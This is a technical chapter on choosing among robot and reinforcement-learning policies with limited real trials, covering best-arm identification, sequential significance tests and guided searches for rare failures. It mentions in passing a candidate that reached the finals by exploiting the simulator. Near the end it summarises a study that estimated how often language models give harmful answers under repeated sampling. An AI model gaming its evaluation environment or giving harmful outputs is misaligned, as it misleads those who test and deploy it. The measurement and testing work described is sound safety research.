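The logs and the simulator have reduced the warehouse company's list from 20 candidates to five finalists, A to E. The company has reserved 300 of its 1,000 real episodes for the final test, so it has 700 to choose with. Dividing these equally would give each finalist 140 episodes. Suppose their true success rates are 85%, 82%, 80%, 76% and 70%, and E became a finalist by exploiting the simulator. After about 80 episodes each, E will usually be well behind, and running it 60 more times won't help the company make the harder choice between A and B. Even with 140 episodes each, in separately drawn conditions, B will outscore A about a quarter of the time.

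The company can reduce this waste by moving trials to the finalists that still have a chance, or by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Stopping early is riskier, because a careless stopping rule produces false results.

### How many policies to try

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, use the term *online evaluation budget* for the number of policies someone can afford to try in the real environment. They estimate how good the best policy found will be for each size of budget. Suppose a company has measured N policies and sorted the results from v₁, the lowest, to v_N. If it had tried only b of them, picked at random, the best result would average about

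$$\hat\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{b}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{b}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of b random picks. With three policies that score 70%, 80% and 90%, a budget of two gives an expected best score of 84.4%. This is a little low because the formula counts cases where the same policy is picked twice. The three possible pairs of different policies have best scores of 80%, 90% and 90%, which average 86.7%.

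Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied this to policies trained from logs for simulated stock trading, city energy management and industrial control. The training method that looked best depended on the budget, and plain imitation of the logged behavior was hard to beat when only a few policies could be tried. Randomly choosing which policies to try worked about as well as choosing them with fitted Q-evaluation, which agrees with the poor Atari results described earlier.

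Their budget limits the number of policies tested rather than the number of episodes, and they treat each measured result as exact. The warehouse company has a fixed number of episodes, so each extra finalist leaves fewer for the others. That is why five random candidates with 200 episodes each did as well as 20 with 50 each in the earlier calculation.

### Dropping the worst finalist each round

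Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and wants to find the one that pays best. In the more familiar bandit problem, the gambler also wants to win money along the way. Here a dropped box does no harm beyond the lost time, so only the final choice matters.

*Successive rejects*, which Audibert, Bubeck and Munos introduced in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010), is a simple method for a fixed budget. It tests all the finalists equally, drops the one with the lowest score, tests the rest equally, and continues until one is left. With K finalists and n episodes, each survivor has run this many episodes by the end of round k:

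$$n_k=\left\lceil\frac{n-K}{L\,(K+1-k)}\right\rceil,\qquad L=\frac12+\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i$$

K + 1 − k is the number of finalists still in the test, so each survivor's total grows as the field shrinks. L keeps the sum within the budget. For five finalists L is 1.783, and 700 episodes give totals of 78, 98, 130 and 195. Here is how the test might go, with made-up results:

| Round | New episodes each | Total each | Scores so far (%) | Dropped |
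|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78 | A 82.1, B 84.6, C 80.8, D 76.9, E 69.2 | E |
| 2 | 20 | 98 | A 83.7, B 84.7, C 79.6, D 77.6 | D |
| 3 | 32 | 130 | A 84.6, B 83.8, C 79.2 | C |
| 4 | 65 | 195 | A 85.1, B 82.6 | B |

The test used 696 episodes. B led after the first two rounds, and the company would have picked B if it had stopped there. A and B each got 55 more episodes than under equal allocation, most of which would otherwise have gone to D and E.

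Giving A and B 195 episodes each instead of 140 modestly lowers the chance that B outscores A, from about 25% to 21%. Running the survivors in the same conditions helps more. If A and B disagree in 13% of conditions, as two policies did in an earlier example, sharing conditions lowers that chance to 16% under equal allocation (140 episodes each) and to 12% with 195 episodes each.

If the five finalists had the same 3-point spread as the original candidates, successive rejects could improve the winner's true success rate by at most 0.2 points. It could help more on a longer list. With all 20 candidates and 700 episodes, the last two would get 110 episodes each instead of 35 under an equal split, and the winner's true rate could rise from 82.3% to at most 83.5%. But the method would drop the first candidate after only 11 episodes per candidate, so an unlucky start could permanently eliminate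 a good policy.

Audibert and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong policy:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\;\le\;\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{n-K}{L\,H}\right),\qquad H=\max_{i\ge2}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where Δᵢ is the gap between the best policy and the i-th best. The 3-point gap between A and B makes H about 2,200. The limit then comes out above 1 for 700 episodes, which says nothing, and it takes about 21,000 episodes to bring it down to 5%. The limit is loose, but any guarantee of finding the very best policy becomes expensive when the runner-up is close. A company that would be content with B doesn't need such a guarantee.

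### Letting similar policies share results

Successive rejects treats the finalists as unrelated and ignores the logged evidence about them. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tries to use both the logs and the relationships among the finalists. The method starts with an off-policy estimate for each candidate and then chooses the real episodes one at a time.

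Their method, A-OPS, rests on the assumption that policies which act alike earn similar returns. The program shows two policies the same sample of logged situations and measures the average distance d between the actions they choose. It then models the true performances of all the candidates as jointly normal, with covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(J(\pi),J(\pi')\bigr)=\sigma^2 e^{-d(\pi,\pi')/\ell}$$

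where σ is the spread among policies and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. This is a *Gaussian process*. Each log estimate counts as one noisy observation of a policy's performance, and so does the return of each real episode. An episode with one policy therefore shifts the predictions for every policy that acts like it. If m is a policy's predicted performance and v the variance of that prediction, the next episode goes to the policy with the highest

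$$u=m+\sqrt{\beta v}$$

The square root increases with uncertainty, so a policy gets a trial if it looks good or if little is known about it. Researchers call u an *upper confidence bound*.

Take three warehouse candidates with an expected success rate of 80% and a spread of 3 points, and leave out the logs for simplicity. P and Q are checkpoints from one run and have a correlation of 0.8, while R comes from another run and has no correlation with them. The company runs P 50 times and it scores only 74%. With √β set to 2, the model gives:

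| Policy | Episodes | Predicted rate | Uncertainty | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 78.7 | 2.7 | 84.0 |
| Q | 0 | 78.9 | 2.8 | 84.5 |
| R | 0 | 80.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 |

The robot has never run Q, but P's poor score has already counted against it. The next episode goes to R.

Konyushkova and colleagues tested A-OPS on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. A-OPS quickly reached lower regret than either the log estimates alone or equal testing. Equal testing did worse than the log estimates throughout, because one or two noisy episodes per policy gave less information than the logs. On the robot-arm tasks, A-OPS had less than half the regret of the log estimates within 100 episodes.

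In tests with parts of the method removed, the log estimates always helped, and letting similar policies share results helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. Choosing the next policy by its upper bound was generally better than testing the policies in turn. When the list grew from 25 to 200 robot-arm policies, the results of equal testing got much worse, while those of A-OPS hardly changed because the extra policies mostly behaved like ones already on the list.

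A-OPS was also tested on a real robot that stacks objects, with 20 policies drawn from a set of 36. Each evaluation consisted of five stacking attempts with different sets of objects. The log estimates already ranked these policies very well, but A-OPS had lower regret after fewer than 200 evaluations. Its results varied a lot between repeats. DeepMind's *Active offline policy selection* (2022), a summary for general readers, says that finding a nearly optimal policy among the 20 took as long as evaluating two policies in the usual way. The saving is partly due to the length of the usual evaluation.

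The researchers then used the model on 69 checkpoints of the best stacking policy. They ran the five it predicted to be best, and all five scored 1.6% to 5.0% higher than the existing version. They gave no margins of error for these small differences.

A model that predicts a policy's return from the results of similar policies could miss the sudden drops that Rahn and colleagues found after single updates, so the company should still run the chosen policy many times. The log estimates can also be misleading. Konyushkova and colleagues found that A-OPS improved on every kind of log estimate they tried, but with the worst kinds, such as importance sampling, it might have done better without the logs. A-OPS makes most sense when the list of policies is long and varied and the logs have ranked earlier policies correctly. For five finalists that the logs have already helped to select, successive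 rejects is simpler and works nearly as well.

### When changing the task takes longer than running it

So far we have assumed that every episode takes the same amount of time to run. In a laboratory, though, swapping the objects on the table can take longer than the episode itself. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) choose both the policy and the task for the next trial, taking this switching time into account.

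Their program trains a small neural network on the results so far to predict the outcome for every pair of policy and task. It makes ten predictions for each pair, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and looks for pairs on which the predictions disagree. It measures disagreement by *expected information gain*, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate ones. If half the predictions give a success rate of 10% and half give 90%, the average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from a trial is about 0.53 bits. If all ten predictions are 50%, the gain is zero because they agree on the odds, even though the outcome itself is still uncertain.

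The program then divides the gain I by the cost of setting up the task:

$$a=\frac{I}{1+\lambda\,c_{\text{switch}}}$$

where λ sets how much cost matters. If λc is 1 for a new task, a gain of 0.53 there counts as 0.27, and a pair with a gain of 0.3 on the task already set up goes first. The program runs each chosen pair three times, retrains the network and chooses again. One time in ten it picks a pair at random.

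Anwar and colleagues replayed existing results from real and simulated robots, with 4 to 11 policies and 29 to 81 tasks. For the same effort, their method estimated each policy's average result on each task more accurately than choosing trials at random. It was barely better than random at predicting the full range of outcomes. With only four or five policies, it generally took less effort to set up a task and run every policy on it before moving to the next.

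The warehouse company should do the same with its finalists, which also lets it compare them under shared conditions. The rest of the method is less useful to the company because it is designed to fill in the whole table of policies and tasks. Anwar and colleagues leave the search for the best policy to future work, and a trial that gives the network a lot of information about how E handles bottles may not help the company decide whether to deploy A.

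### Spending trials on improvement

The company could also use some of its real episodes to train the candidates further. This *fine-tuning* might improve performance more than careful selection would, but it uses the same robot time. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* divides one budget between selection and fine-tuning. The program fine-tunes one candidate for a while, tests it, and forecasts how good it could become with the remaining budget. If the optimistic end of another candidate's forecast is higher, the program switches to that candidate.

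The experiments used simulated legged robots and 16 candidates per dataset. The budget was 160,000 steps, equal to 160 full-length episodes. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is the best result that perfect foresight could have reached, the average scores were:

| Use of the budget | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune the candidate with the best log estimate | 36.7 |
| Test all candidates equally, no fine-tuning | 78.5 |
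| Best original candidate, for reference | 79.0 |
| Switch between candidates while fine-tuning | 85.0 |

Equal testing came within half a point of the best original candidate, so better selection alone could have added at most half a point. The 6.5-point gain over equal testing came from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning did little to make up for a poor choice of candidate. The candidate with the best log estimate averaged 31.0 without fine-tuning and only 36.7 when the whole budget was spent on fine-tuning it.

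*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, July 2026) extended the work to more tasks and a million steps. It changed the forecast to a straight line through each candidate's recent results, and chose the candidate whose forecast fell short of the best result so far by the smallest multiple of its uncertainty. If the best result is 80, a candidate forecast at 78 with an uncertainty of 1 falls short by 2 times its uncertainty. One forecast at 70 with an uncertainty of 8 falls short by only 1.25 times its uncertainty, so it goes next. This method averaged 82.3, compared with 64.3 for fine-tuning one random candidate and 63.1 for fine-tuning all of them equally. It did poorly on tasks where no candidate improved for a long time, because it could use up the whole budget before any candidate showed progress.

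In these later experiments, each fine-tuning task had a single fixed starting state, which is much easier than a warehouse with 1,000 conditions. Fine-tuning also makes old test results out of date, because it changes the policy that was tested. The company should consider fine-tuning if all the finalists are too weak to deploy, and otherwise leave the policies unchanged while it compares them.

### Why a tester can't stop when the difference looks significant

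Suppose the company wants evidence that A is better than the incumbent. It runs both, checks the results after every few trials, and stops as soon as a standard test shows a significant difference at the 5% level. That 5% chance of a false alarm applies only to a single test, run after a number of trials fixed in advance. Each extra look adds another opportunity for a false alarm. If the two policies are equally good, five evenly spaced looks raise the chance of one to about 14%, and twenty looks raise it to about 25%. With no limit on the number of looks, the company would eventually find a significant difference even between two copies of the same policy.

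In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in simulation. When they applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, after every trial, its error rate exceeded the intended limit. They point out that people often make the same mistake by adding trials after an inconclusive test and testing again.

### Evidence that multiplies

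A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. N-SCORE, a test for robot policies, comes from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Xu and colleagues. In each trial, the tester runs the incumbent and the candidate once and gives each a score between 0 and 1, called r₀ and r₁. The evidence X starts at 1, and after every trial

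$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\bigr)$$

The tester stops and declares the candidate better once X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20.

X is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets a fraction ξ of it on the candidate in each trial. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, r₁ − r₀ averages zero or less, so the gambler can't expect to gain, no matter when they stop. If they stop on reaching 20, and the chance of getting there is q, they end with at least 20q on average. This can't exceed the 1 they started with, so q is at most 1/20. The general form of this argument is *Ville's inequality*. It limits the chance that X ever reaches 20, so the tester can check after each trial and stop whenever they like.

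With ξ at 0.5, X grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the incumbent succeeds, and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. If the candidate succeeds and the incumbent fails every time, X is 17.1 after seven trials and 25.6 after eight, so the test passes the threshold of 20 and stops at eight. A company that compares nine candidates with the incumbent has nine chances of a false alarm. It can split the 5% evenly among the nine comparisons, which raises the threshold for each to 9 × 20 = 180. A candidate that wins every trial then needs 13 trials to pass it.

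Real comparisons are rarely so clear-cut. For example, two policies might have success rates of 83% and 80%, with only the better one succeeding in 8% of conditions and only the worse one in 5%. With ξ at 0.5, the evidence X tends to shrink over time even though the candidate is the better policy. A win followed by a loss multiplies X by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the candidate's surplus of wins is too small to make up for that. With the best value of ξ, about 0.23, the test takes roughly 860 trials on average.

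The tester doesn't know the best ξ in advance but can adjust it as results come in, as long as each value depends only on earlier trials. N-SCORE sorts the earlier scores into bins, estimates how often each combination of results occurs, and picks the ξ that would make the evidence grow fastest. A poor choice of ξ delays the decision but doesn't make a false alarm more likely.

If the tester knew that the gap was 3 points, sequential testing would save almost nothing. A fixed test of whether the candidate is better needs about 890 shared conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Sequential testing saves many trials when the gap is larger than the tester planned for. If the candidate alone succeeds in 18% of conditions and the incumbent alone in 3%, the sequential test stops after about 50 trials on average, about 840 fewer than the fixed test.

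The guarantee limits how often a candidate that isn't better will pass. The N-SCORE paper's main theorem instead states a limit on the chance that a candidate that passes isn't better, but the proof doesn't establish that. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates separately, 10 of which are real improvements, and the test detects 8 of those. It may also pass 5% of the other 90, or four or five policies. A third or more of the candidates that passed would then not be real improvements.

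### What sequential tests have saved

STEP, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues proposed in 2025, works only for success-or-failure outcomes and needs a maximum number of trials, such as 500, set in advance. Before testing starts, a program works out which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial. It divides the allowed chance of a false alarm evenly over the trials and includes as many stopping combinations as that allows. Because the maximum is fixed, STEP can use the whole allowance, whereas N-SCORE reserves some for trials that may never happen.

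STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and the saving over a fixed-size test can be much larger. Across three simulated tasks, it needed a total of 392 trials per policy to reach its decisions, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for the fixed plan. On a real towel-folding robot, it distinguished two checkpoints of one training run, with success rates of 56% and 92%, after 19 to 23 trials each instead of 50. But those trials used only five starting arrangements, ten times each, so they are weak evidence about other arrangements. In two comparisons where the observed gaps were 8 and 9 points, no method reached a decision after 100 trials per policy. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that gaps of that size require a maximum of about 500 trials per policy.

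In March 2026, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues tested N-SCORE on existing data from over 4,500 real robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones. Some of the data came from the Toyota Research Institute study, which had recorded whether each attempt succeeded and how many steps of the task the robot completed. The table shows the total number of trials each method would have used on five simulated and five real tasks. If a method reached no decision on a task, the total includes all of that task's trials.

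| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

The advertised saving of up to 70% was measured in simulation with partial credit. On the real robot, the saving was 43%. Most of the extra saving comes from the scoring rather than N-SCORE itself, since an older sequential method that also accepts partial credit needed 604 and 260 trials. N-SCORE's own advantage was clearer when scores were continuous. It separated all four policies in a public robot benchmark with 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of them. For two reinforcement-learning policies balancing a pendulum, N-SCORE needed 267 trials per policy and the older method needed 677.

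Partial credit helps because it distinguishes between failures. A robot that drops the apple after cutting it has shown more skill than one that never finds the knife. On the apple task, scoring with partial credit led to a decision after 29 trials per policy, while scoring only success or failure had not led to one after 50.

However, partial credit also changes what is being compared. A policy that always completes exactly four of five steps has an average score of 0.8 but a success rate of zero. Another that finishes half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both measures. N-SCORE would correctly rank the first policy higher by average score, but a warehouse that ships only finished orders would be wrong to deploy it. The company should use partial credit only if partial progress is worth something to it, or if it has checked that its policies with higher scores also succeed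 more often.

### Finding a good policy or proving that one is better

These methods serve two different aims: finding a good policy and proving that one policy beats another. If A and B are a point apart, a company that only wants a good policy loses one point by picking the wrong one. Proving that A beats B takes more trials as the gap shrinks, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. A company that insists on a significant result before it chooses will therefore use most of its robot time comparing policies that are nearly equal, where the choice matters least.

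In the successive-rejects example, A finished 2.6 points ahead of B. Even if the two ran in the same conditions and their outcomes differed in 13% of them, the standard error of that difference is also 2.6 points. For policies this close, N-SCORE's evidence would typically have reached about 2 after 195 trials, far short of 20. The company should still pick A, since nothing favors B, but it hasn't shown that A is better. A's 85.1% is also probably too high, because A was selected for its high score.

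For the warehouse, successive rejects is enough to choose among the finalists, and A-OPS would be worth the trouble only with a long list and trustworthy logs. A sequential test makes sense when someone needs proof, for example before replacing an incumbent that already works. STEP suits success-or-failure results with a known maximum number of trials, and N-SCORE suits graded scores or a test with no fixed end. The company should choose the finalist first and then start the evidence at 1 with fresh trials. That leaves only one comparison, so the threshold is 20 instead of the 100 it would need if it tested all five finalists against the incumbent from the start.

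## Looking for rare failures and failures outside the test pool

The tests so far count every failed pick the same, whether the robot drops a box or swings its arm into a worker. Suppose finalist A causes an accident in one pick out of 1,000 and finalist B in one out of 100,000. Accidents would then lower A's success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points more than B's, far too little to show up in the company's tests. But over a million picks, A would cause about 1,000 accidents and B about 10.

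### What a clean record proves

If a policy causes an accident in a fraction φ of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes pass without one is

$$(1-\varphi)^n\approx e^{-\varphi n}$$

This chance falls to 5% when φn is about 3. After n episodes without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is therefore about 3/n. If the company runs A and B for 300 episodes each, both finish without an accident about 74% of the time. Both then have an upper limit of 1%, although A is 100 times as dangerous. Showing that a policy's rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 accident-free episodes, or nearly 14 months of non-stop running, but even B would almost certainly have an accident in that time.

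The limit holds only for a policy chosen before the test. If all five finalists cause accidents in 1% of episodes, each has a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without an accident, but the chance that at least one of them does is 22%.

Some accidents are so harmful that even a tiny rate matters. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagined a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. A policy that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles is worse than deploying none. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to rule that out.

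### Finding failures with the help of earlier checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to find failures in fewer episodes. They studied a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After training for fewer than 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing could therefore take longer than training and still find no failures.

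A policy that rarely fails provides too few failures to learn from. But its earlier checkpoints failed more often, and the training program had already recorded when they failed. The researchers trained a neural network, called a *failure predictor*, on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. They left out the earliest part of training, when the policy failed very often. Running the predictor takes far less time than running an episode.

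To search for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks for the car, or 10,000 random starting poses for the humanoid. It runs the policy only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this with new draws until the policy fails. The table gives medians over five policies for each task:

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
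| Episodes to the first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

The time savings are smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the humanoid. On a real robot, where each episode takes minutes, the saving in episodes would matter more. The researchers also tried rerunning the conditions in which the humanoid had fallen during training. This method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it never found one for one of the five policies, because that policy had learned to handle those conditions.

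### Estimating how often a policy fails

Finding a failure quickly doesn't reveal how often it will happen in use, because the search tries difficult conditions far more often than they occur. Importance sampling, the method used earlier to reweight logs, corrects for this. If p(c) is the share of condition c in the deployment distribution, q(c) its share in the test, and yᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

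$$\hat\varphi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)}\,y_i$$

Suppose that 1% of the warehouse's picks involve a glass jar at the edge of a shelf, and the predictor rates these as the most dangerous. The company runs 1,000 episodes, half of them with such jars. Each jar episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other episode 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot has four accidents, all with jars, the estimate is 4 × 0.02/1,000, or 8 accidents per 100,000 picks. The raw rate of 4 in 1,000 is 50 times this estimate. A thousand random episodes would probably have included no accidents.

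The estimate is unbiased as long as the test includes every condition in which the policy can fail. The predictor affects only the estimate's variance. Uesato and colleagues proved that the variance is smallest when q(c) is proportional to p(c)√f(c), where f(c) is the true chance of failure in condition c. So if the policy is 100 times as likely to fail in one condition as in another, the tester should multiply the first condition's p(c) by a factor 10 times as large. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, the method needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000.

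A predictor that misses a danger can make the estimate misleading. One accident in an ordinary pick would add 1.98/1,000 to the warehouse estimate, raising it from 8 to about 206 per 100,000. If ordinary picks cause rare accidents, most tests will give an estimate that is too low, as can happen with logs. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

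### Choosing the most reliable of 50 policies

The same researchers used their method to choose among 50 humanoid checkpoints spaced evenly through training, again leaving out the early part. After 500,000 random test episodes, apparently shared among all the checkpoints, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only pick one of those at random. Predictor-guided testing soon exposed the weak checkpoints, and the checkpoint chosen with it failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

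The researchers checked the choices by running every checkpoint for another 160,000 random episodes, 8 million in all. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last checkpoint was not a safe choice. Two checkpoints never failed even in this larger test, so the researchers counted each as failing once in 160,000 episodes. This assumption probably understates the benefit of guided testing.

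A tester who picks the policy with the lowest estimated failure rate still faces the winner's curse, which could be dangerous here because the estimate will also be low for a policy whose failures the predictor misses. These checkpoints came from a single run, but the warehouse candidates come from several. The company should therefore train the predictor on failures from all of them and run additional random tests on the finalist it prefers.

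### Do weak and strong policies fail in the same places?

The method assumes that strong checkpoints fail in similar conditions to weak ones, only less often. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is the difficulty of the condition multiplied by the weakness of the policy:

$$f(c,\pi)=g(c)\,h(\pi)$$

Suppose an early checkpoint breaks one jar in 10, the final policy breaks one in 1,000, and both fail 20 times as often with jars as with boxes. The early checkpoint provides 100 times as many jar failures to learn from. A predictor trained on it greatly overestimates the final policy's risk, but it still directs the search toward jars, and the importance weights correct for how often the test uses them. If the final policy has a weakness that the early checkpoint lacked, such as moving so fast that it knocks over neighboring items, the early checkpoint's records won't show it.

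Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provided data for checking this assumption. In October 2026, they reported rerunning thousands of conditions from three training logs with the final policy. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Task | Recorded failures that failed again | Recorded successes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | about 40% | 0.5% |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | about 40% | 4% |
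| Driving on a road | about 60% | 6% |

The final policy was about ten times as likely to fail in conditions where the log recorded a failure as in conditions where it recorded a success, and the ratio was far higher in parking. But more than half of the final humanoid's failures came in conditions where the log recorded a success. Some of these changes from success to failure may be due to chance rather than training. The final policies failed in 1% to 13% of conditions, so we can learn little from these results about accidents that happen once in 100,000 episodes.

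Later methods use the records more actively. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) starts from a recorded failure and makes the changes that most increase the predicted chance of failure. It reported finding 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling, and more varied ones. DreamTest replaces the predictor with a learned world model that simulates the whole episode. With 50 test runs per method, it found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method. The averages were 21.5 and 17.6 with the humanoid, a difference that could be chance, and 12.2 and 6.8 in driving.

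### Why failure counts can't rank policies

Xu, Wang and colleagues counted only new failures because searches that start from old ones often return to them, and repeats would inflate the count. On the driving task, DreamTest found 12.2 new failures when it ranked fresh random roads but fewer than five when it altered recorded failures, because it spent many of its 50 runs on roads already known to cause failure.

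The number of failures found also depends on the search method. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of the software that drives a commercial truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which puts the 95% upper limit on the collision rate at 0.15%. The paper then compares two searches, each trained for 1,000 episodes and evaluated on 300 more. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find errors that cause a crash, and it succeeded in 94.6% of episodes. The other search trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused crashes in about 3% of episodes, but its errors were more likely to occur and its crashes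 were more varied.

Neither percentage is the truck's crash rate, even in simulation, because both depend on the stress test's settings. When the researchers changed only the test's learning rate, it crashed the same truck in anywhere from 3% to 96% of episodes. Two equally good trucks tested at those two extremes would have appeared to differ 32-fold in crash rate. The random errors represent the largest errors that a sensor meeting the specification should make, rather than measurements from real sensors. The searches are valuable because engineers can study the crashes. In five of the nine crashes that the generative model caused, the truck could still have braked in time.

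Equal effort makes a comparison fairer, but the failure count, like a test made only of hard picks, still ignores how common the conditions are. To rank candidates by risk, the company needs to weight each failure by how often its conditions occur. It should also use the same number of runs and an equally good predictor for each candidate.

A language model that refuses a request nearly every time may still occasionally give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The Llama model initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than a Qwen model, but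 to more after 1,000 answers per request.

Angell and colleagues estimated these small probabilities with importance sampling. They changed the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. But harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to predict how risk grows with the number of requests, but assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test.

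Engineers have similar doubts about artificial driving scenarios. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 testing methods to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners considered most of the methods useful but repeatedly asked whether the dangerous scenarios were realistic. They also had no agreed way to decide when testing is complete. They particularly liked one method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle safely, because small differences between systems matter most there.

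### How many episodes a guarantee takes

In April 2026, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, gave an upper limit that allows for a guided estimate being too low by chance. The tester draws a fixed share of episodes from the deployment distribution and the rest from the conditions that look dangerous, so that no weight can exceed some value W. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is then no higher than

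$$\hat\varphi+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where V is the variance of the weighted results. In the test with glass jars, W is 1.98 and the estimate is 8 accidents per 100,000. At 95% confidence, the second term adds about 11 per 100,000, but the third adds 1,700. The guaranteed limit is therefore 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 random episodes without an accident.

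Dietrich and colleagues got better results than random testing on two tasks where failures were more common. One was a simulated drone that failed 1.37% of the time. A million episodes gave an upper limit of 1.38% on its failure rate, compared with 1.43% from random testing. The other task, a car braking behind another, had a failure rate of 0.85%. For an accident rate of 1 in 100,000, the third term alone would require more than 860,000 episodes, nearly three times as many as random testing would need if it found no failures.

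A better formula couldn't remove the difficulty entirely, because a guided test that spends extra time on some conditions must spend less on others. If accidents happen in conditions where the predicted risk is low, the guided test is less likely to find them than a random test of the same length. The company can rely on the predictor and run fewer episodes. If it instead wants a guarantee that holds even when the predictor is wrong, guided testing doesn't reduce the number of episodes it needs.

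### Conditions that nobody listed

All these methods draw from a known set of conditions. If a customer introduces a kind of packaging that nobody has tested, the company has no results to weight or search, but it can still compare what its candidate policies would do. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing policies that agree with each other on unfamiliar inputs. They assume that good policies resemble each other while bad ones are bad in different ways, and call this the "Karenina hypothesis" after the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*.

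The tester first sets the range of inputs that might occur. For each pair of policies, a program called a *verifier* then finds the largest difference between their actions anywhere in that range. It does this by asking whether any input makes the two differ by at least some amount, and narrowing the amount until it has the maximum. A policy's *disagreement score* is its average over the other policies. Here is a made-up example in which the largest differences are in gripping force, in newtons:

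| Policy | From P | From Q | From R | From S | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Q | 2 | – | 3 | 8 | 4.3 |
| R | 3 | 3 | – | 10 | 5.3 |
| S | 9 | 8 | 10 | – | 9.0 |

The program removes the highest-scoring quarter of the policies, which here is S. It then recalculates the scores and repeats until the remaining policies agree with each other roughly equally well.

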